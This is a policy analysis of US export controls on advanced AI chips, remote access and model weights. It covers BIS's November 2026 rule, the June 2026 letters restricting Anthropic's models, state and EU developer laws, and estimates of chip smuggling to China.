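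According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS added that the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing their chips. The position of a Chinese company that rented its chips instead of buying them remained uncertain.

### What section 744.24 requires

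BIS addressed renting in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, following an executive order. Its main addition to the EAR is section 744.24, under which anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence on knowing that:

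- the chips are going to a data centre in any foreign country; and
- the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that the covered companies receive at the data centre. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s from the same operator would therefore seem to put that operator over the limit, although none of them comes near the limit alone.

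BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to covered companies from the rest.

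The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes customers from other countries that train models for a D:5 company, take part in training them, or provide models to such a company. A Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s to run a model for clients in China could therefore trigger the requirement. The new rule also covers running a finished model, whereas BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered only training.

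#### Customer checks and presumed knowledge

Exporters still need a licence only if they know of a prohibited use, but BIS has made it much harder to claim ignorance. A server maker must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

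The ownership check could stop a Chinese company from escaping the rule by moving its headquarters to Singapore. However, BIS based the licence requirement on the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent, and mentioned ownership and control in a note on what exporters should ask. According to Holland & Knight, the note "appears to adopt an expansive reading" of ultimate parent. A supplier may therefore have to decide whether the requirement covers a company run from Singapore whose largest shareholder lives in Shenzhen.

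Suppliers may also find it difficult to get the information, because existing contracts may not entitle them to ask about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that later providing D:5 companies with more than the permitted computing would require one.

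#### Existing data centres and the 90-day window

The requirement also applies if a data centre changes how it uses its chips after delivery. The company that has the chips at that point needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that provided this much computing to covered companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

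The Malaysian operator from the earlier example owns 3,000 H100s and has rented 1,000 of them to a Shanghai AI company since December 2025. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence by February, although it could probably avoid this by cutting the rental to 750 chips. If it applies, BIS will review the application case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not specified what it will consider, or what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence when the 90 days end.

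#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre does not count towards the requirement if it provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the definition covers only tools that companies built to sort or recommend what they offer their users and that have no other function. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

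The exemption could apply if the Shanghai company used its 1,000 chips only to rank products for an online shop, but not if it also used them for a language model that writes the product descriptions. This exemption is the only part of section 744.24 where the need for a licence depends on the model's purpose. That purpose may be hard to check, since data centre operators usually do not see what their customers' programs do.

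### Five new destinations, and the United Arab Emirates

Section 744.24 applies worldwide. Separately, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month.

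Section 744.24 has no such exemption for American companies. The country rule lets an American cloud provider import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but Section 744.24 will require one if the provider rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

Law firms have described the list of destinations differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only the five countries in its summary of the rule, and most of the early alerts do the same. Holland & Knight, writing on 1 December, adds the United Arab Emirates. The difference seems to be mostly one of presentation, because the Emirates have a licence requirement of their own but BIS did not add them to its group of five diversion risks. According to *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, the rule preserves the treatment that BIS gave the Emirates in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve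 them, and certain approved recipients need none. BIS had announced that these recipients would include the Emirati government.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It gave factories abroad fewer ways to show that a chip is not subject to the controls, which made it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made there. This change affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

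### What 12 million TPP can train

About 760 of Nvidia's H100s would put an operator over the limit of 12 million TPP. So would 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review. The limit is less than half the annual allowance per customer in the AI Diffusion Rule. The 760 H100s would need about one megawatt of power, while in May 2025 BIS advised extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts.

To see what a customer could train just below the limit, assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, which is typical of a well-run training job:

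760 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP per day

At this rate, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four months and one of 10²⁶ FLOP takes over ten years. Using the earlier estimates of training compute, specific models would take this long:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2020) | 10²⁰ | 6 minutes |
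| xTrimoPGLM | 6 × 10²³ | 3 weeks |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The limit therefore greatly affects companies that want to train the most advanced general models, since nobody would spend ten years on one training run. It hardly affects the training of specialised biological models. A Chinese laboratory could rent enough chips to train the equivalent of Evo 2 in one summer without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

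DeepSeek-V3 falls in between. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. If it had rented them abroad under the new rule, the data centre would have been well over the limit. With 760 chips, the final run would have taken about five months instead of just under two. The estimate in the table is about a month shorter because DeepSeek's chips ran at less than the assumed 40% of their peak speed. The delay would have been inconvenient but not prohibitive, although a smaller cluster would also have slowed the earlier experiments.

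Fine-tuning is even easier, since it typically takes about one percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which the 760 chips could supply in about 30 hours. The chips could also use a 70-billion-weight model to process Unit 8200's 100 billion words of conversations in less than a day. An army could therefore stay below the limit for many intelligence tasks, unless it wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once.

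The limit will also allow better models as training methods improve. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 760 H100s just over a year to train. If the compute needed for the same performance falls threefold each year, the training time will drop to about four months by the end of 2027. Newer chips partly offset this. The B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so a cluster at the limit performs about a third fewer 16-bit operations per second with 223 B300s than with 334 B200s.

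### What else the limit misses

TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for three days puts the data centre over the limit, but one that rents 750 for six weeks does not, although the second company gets more computing.

BIS also counts the computing at each data centre or linked group of data centres, not the total a customer rents. A company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. It would have trouble using all 3,500 to train a single large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". But it could easily use them for separate experiments, fine-tuning or running finished models.

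The largest gap may be for data centres in the United States. National Law Review notes that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover computing that a Chinese company rents there. BIS may consider this less dangerous because American authorities can investigate a data centre at home more easily than one in Johor. The operator and its staff are also subject to the restrictions on US persons who knowingly support WMD or military-intelligence uses.

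The older end-use rules still apply to small amounts of computing abroad. If the Malaysian operator knows that a customer is training a model to help design nerve agents, it needs a licence even below 12 million TPP.

### A test without a weapon in it

BIS justifies the November rule by citing the uses named in the May 2025 policy statement and some others. It wrote that this much computing can train and run models that support military and intelligence activities, including "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction", cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the licence requirement depends on the amount of computing and the location of a headquarters, so nobody has to show that a customer intends any of these uses.

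Rules based on chip counts and customer ownership solve the main problem of applying end-use rules to training, which is that nobody may have decided yet what the model is for. A data centre can still count its chips and find out who owns its customers. A weapons programme cannot avoid these rules simply by describing its project as harmless.

The drawback is that the test no longer distinguishes dangerous projects from harmless ones. A Chinese drug company that wants 1,000 chips for cancer research needs a licence just as a defence contractor would. BIS can still consider the model's purpose when it reviews the application, and that may decide whether the data centre gets the licence. But the applicant then has to persuade BIS that the project is acceptable, whereas under the end-use rules BIS would have to show what the supplier knew.

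Country Group D:5 is also a list of countries under arms embargoes, rather than of states that BIS suspects of building WMD. It includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, according to Katten. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, but it is not in the group, so a Pakistani company could rent 5,000 chips in a foreign data centre without triggering section 744.24. Only the general end-use rules could apply, and only if the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

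### Does BIS have the authority?

Congress gave BIS power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. Someone who rents a chip by the hour receives none of these, only the results of a calculation. BIS took this view in the earlier advice that WilmerHale quotes, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access through cloud computing. The bill has had some support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale think this support from BIS suggests it believed it needed a new law, and conclude that its authority for all parts of the November rule is unclear. They also see signs of disagreement within the government. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council,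 which is unusual for an agency to say of its own regulation.

A supporter of the rule can answer that BIS is still regulating chips. If a server maker knows that its chips will go to a data centre that serves Chinese companies, the sale is an ordinary export, and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. This seems to be the legally strongest part of the rule.

BIS has a weaker but still plausible argument when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after receiving the chips. The EAR already treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer, as when the dairy passes its pump to a nerve-agent plant. But the data centre, unlike the dairy, keeps its equipment and only changes who may use it. If every change of customer were a transfer, BIS could regulate a great deal of cloud computing without mentioning services.

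The 90-day requirement is the hardest part to defend. An operator that rented out its chips before the rule took effect has not changed anything since, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the operator would be violating without a licence. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with future export restrictions. It can refuse to license their next purchase of chips without having to show that the present contract violates a prohibition.

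BIS also claimed that part of the practice was already illegal. Since October 2023, another section of the EAR has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says that this includes chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing, and it advises violators to report themselves. In the Malaysian example, the Shanghai company uses only a third of the 3,000 chips, so the past rental would not be a violation on this reading, but renting 1,600 of them could have been.

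One could reasonably say that a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant, but the companies concerned had good reason to read the rule differently. In April 2024, when BIS published corrections to the 2023 rules, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that BIS had not discussed whether it might impose "further controls" on rented computing. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

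Even the rule's supporters in Congress have described it as new. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". If renting the chips was a loophole, it was presumably legal before November 2026.

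## Why control the inputs and not the models?

Officials worry about what trained models could do in the wrong hands, but BIS has put most of its effort into chips and data centres. An American company needs a licence to send one H100 to Shanghai, while the Commerce Control List has had no entry for AI model weights since November 2026.

Some of the technical and legal reasons for not controlling models are much stronger than others. BIS has departed from this practice twice, with a rule it never enforced and a letter that shut down two of the most advanced American models for more than two weeks. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have placed duties directly on the companies that develop large models.

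### Weights are easy to copy

A customs officer can open a crate of chips but has little chance of finding a model file in encrypted internet traffic. The 140-gigabyte file of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the sender still has the original. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would take about 12 hours to send over the same connection.

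A single leak of a model's weights also does lasting damage, because whoever gets them can make as many copies as they like. A chip control, by contrast, still blocks nineteen chips in twenty if smugglers get the other one through. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2025 that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards.

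However, BIS made these points to justify a control on weights. Copying defeats a control only after someone has published or stolen the file. Until then, the weights are on a known company's servers, and a government can order that company to guard them. Easy copying is therefore a good argument for acting early, but controlling chips is only one way to do so.

### Published information and free speech

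The EAR do not apply to most published information and software. An item counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the EAR, while a developer that sends the same file privately to one customer in China may need a licence. The exclusion lets scientists publish without asking permission, and a licence requirement achieves little once everyone has the file, although exempting the wider release looks backwards from a security point of view.

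BIS wrote this exclusion and can make exceptions to it. Since 2020, for example, files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm have stayed subject to the EAR even when posted online. BIS could try to do the same for model weights, but that would raise free speech issues under the First Amendment.

Two academics tested this in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to put encryption programs on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. The court then withdrew the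 decision and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before they ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not strike down the export rules but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the relaxed version. It also noted that national security interests can outweigh the protection.

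It is uncertain how far these cases would protect model weights. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run, but an optimisation program produces the weights, and nobody can learn an idea by reading a list of 70 billion numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to restrict a program because of what it does when it runs. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, and a ban on publishing would closely resemble the licensing system in *Bernstein*. The speech argument probably offers real protection to developers of open-weight models, but very little to companies that keep their weights secret and sell access.

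### A control list needs something to measure

The Commerce Control List identifies a type of vacuum pump used in uranium enrichment partly by the width of its inlet, which must be at least 380 millimetres and does not change from one year to the next.

No comparable measurement exists for how dangerous a model is. The number of weights indicates a model's size but not whether it contains information about virology. Evaluators can test for dangerous knowledge, but the result depends on how they prompt the model and whether its safeguards are on, and a later owner can change the model by fine-tuning it.

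In 2025 BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared. The government still seemed to be looking for one in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. At the end of that month, the law firm HSF Kramer noted that the government had not published the review's definitions or standards.

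Chips are a better target for controls than models because a regulator can count them, and because a buyer can train a model further but cannot turn 700 chips into 7,000. Uncertainty about use is not a reason to prefer chips, since a regulator cannot tell the intended use of either one by inspecting it.

### Asking a model a question was not an export

Most people who use a leading American model send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had consistently held that using cloud-based software remotely is not an export unless the user receives technology or source code. Companies relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the agency's website in June 2026.

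BIS kept to this position in the AI Diffusion Rule. It wanted foreign customers to be able to use even the most advanced models through applications and APIs (interfaces that let one program send requests to another), and it placed no new restrictions on this kind of access.

That approach has a security benefit as well as a commercial one. A developer can see what remote customers do and close their accounts, as Anthropic did with the hackers of GTG-1002, but it can't do this to someone who has a copy of the weights. However, those hackers could use Claude only because access was open. An advisory opinion is a weak barrier because the agency that issued it can change its position, as BIS did in 2026 for both models and chips.

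### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added the first entry for AI models to the Commerce Control List, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

Sending such weights to any other country would have required a licence. An exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied destinations, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, store weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries if they met BIS's security conditions. For most other recipients, BIS would have refused the licence by default.

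BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced entirely abroad on controlled chips, in a clause that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. A Brazilian company that trained a very large model in São Paulo on Nvidia chips, for example, would have needed an American licence to send the model to its own subsidiary in Argentina. If American cloud providers trained such a model for the US subsidiary of a company based outside the allied group, BIS told them to treat this as a red flag that the weights might leave the country and to ask what the customer intended.

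BIS gave practical reasons for the limit of 10²⁶. Companies already stored smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered models of similar size, so controlling the smaller models "would be ineffective". Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

By the earlier estimates, Grok 4 was trained with five times the compute limit, GPT-4 with a fifth of it, and the largest version of the genome model Evo 2 with about 2% of it. BIS's example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, but the best-known models of that kind used far too little compute for the control to cover them.

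#### Why open weights were exempt

Open-weight models were exempt at any size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open publication, which lets small research groups study a model's safety, governments examine its risks, and small companies build products that the large developers would not, such as many of the leading translation applications. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

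Two further exemptions followed from this one:

- A company could fine-tune an open model and keep the result secret without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if its training had taken less computation than would be needed to match the best open model, because nobody would bother to steal something worse than what they could download.

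Under the second exemption, the control would have loosened as open models improved, wherever they came from. For example, a Chinese company could have exempted some American models from the control by publishing a better open model.

The general exemption for open weights also left an obvious loophole. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could have published them, making them available to anyone in India, China or Iran. BIS seems to have relied on commercial interest to prevent this, since it noted that developers guard their most advanced models closely.

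#### How the control ended

Nobody found out how well the control would have worked. According to Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it planned to rescind the rule. The entry formally stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Holland & Knight list it among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026, along with the claim over weights produced abroad. BIS did not mention model weights when it announced the November rule.

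### The letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Another US company had warned that researchers had found a way around safeguards against misuse of Anthropic's models in cyberattacks. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, and treated giving a foreign person access to them as an export. The access rule applied to foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

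Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days. It was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards for the public, and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected users. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that other countries must now assume Washington can withdraw access to the best American models within days. They advise those countries, among other things, to keep open-weight models as a fallback. If many customers do so, a control meant to keep American models from adversaries could increase the use of Chinese ones.

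The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide.

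HSF Kramer attributes the quick ending to Anthropic working with the government on its concerns rather than going to court. During the episode, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship. If it collects this information, a similar order might not have to shut out American users as well.

### Was the first letter lawful?

The department cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets it place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China or Russia.

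There is a reasonable case for the letter. The weights of Mythos are an American product that Anthropic has not published, and the EAR cover most American goods, software and technology by default. A model that finds and exploits unknown software vulnerabilities would be useful to a military intelligence service. Mayer Brown, which is critical of the letter overall, accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for the claim of risk. Section 744.22(b) is meant for cases where BIS sees a danger before it has written a general rule. Courts have little room to intervene because Congress exempted export controls from the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

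Most of the objections concern how far the letter went:

- **Is a model "technology"?** The 2018 act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else. According to Mayer Brown, the letter does not identify what that something else is. The EAR do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and meant things like engineering models.
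- **Is an answer an export?** A user who puts a question to Fable receives text, and the weights stay where they are. BIS's three advisory opinions point against calling this an export. So does the unpassed Remote Access Security Act, as it does for rented chips.
- **Why the whole world?** Section 744.22 lists particular countries. Mayer Brown call it unprecedented to use the section for a licence requirement that applies to every foreigner, whatever their nationality or purpose.
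- **Was the procedure right?** The part of the 2018 act on emerging technologies provides for a review by several agencies and a period for public comment before the government identifies such a technology. The department wrote to one company, and gave it an hour and a half.

Classifying the models as technology matters because of how the EAR treat foreigners inside the United States. Showing technology or source code to a foreign engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to the engineer's home country, but sharing a program in machine-readable form does not. If the department had treated the models as ordinary finished software, it would have struggled to apply the letter to Anthropic's own staff.

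A letter forbidding Anthropic to send Mythos's weights to China would probably have survived a challenge. The requirement for a licence before a Canadian could ask Fable a question is much harder to defend. ECCN 4E091 was still formally in force at the time, but it would not have helped the department because it covered the transfer of weights, not remote access.

#### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

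Legion, an Anthropic customer and legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in June 2026 after its Canadian teams lost access to Fable 5. It asked the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. That was a sensible argument, because a claim that an agency acted outside its powers can survive when ordinary review is unavailable.

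No court seems to have published a ruling on the letter's legality. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, which gave Legion back the access it had sued for. Courts normally dismiss a request to block an order that no longer exists, unless the government is likely to repeat it. The legal question therefore remains open, and BIS still has the power it cited in section 744.22(b). According to WilmerHale, the November 2026 rule added another provision for is-informed letters, covering "specified" items.

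### Laws that put duties on developers

Some lawmakers instead require developers to assess and report on the risks of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but do not require a licence to offer the model abroad.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| In force | Duties since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
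| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Similar to California's |

By the estimates used earlier, GPT-4 exceeds only the European threshold, Grok 4 exceeds all three, and DeepSeek-V3 is below all of them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer can dispute this, but otherwise must carry out the duties in the table. The act exempts open-weight models from some of its other requirements but not from these. A General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign it must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They also promise not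 to release a model unless they judge its remaining risks acceptable. Developers who don't sign, such as Meta, still have to comply with the act. The European Commission can fine them and, in serious cases, order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation,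 but it does not approve models before their release.

New York's RAISE Act originally included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the ban was dropped. New York still requires developers to report most incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

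These laws avoid several of the problems with export controls on models. The regulator deals with a known company before the weights leave its servers, so it doesn't have to trace copies. It also doesn't have to define a dangerous model in advance, because compute only determines who must run the tests. Heim and Koessler defend a similarly limited role for compute thresholds.

But the laws are not designed to prevent proliferation to states. The EU AI Act excludes models used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a model that an intelligence service trained for itself. SB 53 and the RAISE Act work only if the developer is within the legal reach of the US state that passed the law, so they could not make a weapons laboratory abroad publish a safety framework.

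### What each approach can stop

The approaches work against different routes by which a foreign state could obtain a useful model:

| Route | Chip and data-centre controls | 2025 control on weights | June 2026 letter | Laws on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company trains a leading general model | Can slow it | No effect | No effect | Only if it serves those markets |
| Weapons laboratory trains a small biological model | Little effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
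| Army downloads an open-weight model | Can limit how many copies it runs | No effect | No effect | Possible tests before release |
| Spies steal a closed American model | Can limit how many copies they run | Security rules for storage abroad | No effect | Security duties |
| State-backed hackers use an American model remotely | No effect | No effect | Cuts them off | Possible safeguards and monitoring |

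The letter was the only measure that directly cut off remote use, but it cut off hospitals and banks as well as hackers. A foreign intelligence service could switch to an open-weight model, though for now it would be less capable in cyber operations. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten, as Woodward and Rogoyski report.

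All the approaches are weak against theft. The storage conditions in the 2025 rule applied only to weights that a company stored outside the United States, and American developers can keep their most valuable models at home. California asks large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but does not set a security standard that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

These measures do little about a small biological model trained abroad, below all the compute thresholds, by a developer that does not depend on an American company's weights or servers. For such a model, BIS has only the end-use rules and the Entity List.

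## Do the controls stop the uses they name?

Restrictions on chips could cut China's total computing power without making its best models much worse. They could also hold back the models without hindering any weapons programme. Analysts have estimated how much computing power China gets despite the controls and how far its models trail American ones, but these estimates don't measure what a Chinese weapons laboratory or intelligence unit has had to do without.

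### How many chips do smugglers move?

Analysts have to estimate the scale of chip smuggling by extrapolating from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk and ship part of the order on to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the total could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

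Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 provides, whichever chips supply it. The median would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Epoch AI combined two estimates:

- For diversion, it added up the chips in public allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may have gone elsewhere, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. The median was about 530,000.
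- For resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median was about 700,000.

The two medians are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged chips, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations.

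### Supermicro, Megaspeed and smaller cases

American prosecutors accuse several people at the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The stated buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI data centres in Thailand. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the conspirators used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real servers and put them on dummies, which they showed to compliance officers. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the servers to China, although prosecutors seem to believe most of the rest went there too.

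Officials told reporters Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had far too little data-centre space for its orders. BIS has listed that problem as a red flag since May 2025. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag.

Other cases are much smaller. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its founder pleaded guilty over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips they exported or tried to export, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Members of the smuggling network relabelled the chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia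 GPUs to China* reports that prosecutors also charged four people who allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor to ship hundreds of chips.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most important case without charges. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in the company's data centres. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation. They cited 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration but announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

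The investigation became a political scandal that month, and BIS issued its remote-access rule within days.

The cases show that smugglers can move chips by the tens of thousands and that investigators need years to catch up. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, more than double what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. But the cases provide little evidence about weapons. The one buyer whose business Epoch AI describes was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which ordered $120 million worth of servers containing 2,400 H100s.

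### How much computing power does China rent?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggling and renting abroad together roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese AI companies had from domestic chips and legal imports, Hindustan Times reports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article on the institute's research, puts the 2026 total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about one million rented abroad. If both figures come from the same model, smugglers supplied about 1.3 million. That is twice Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, though within its range.

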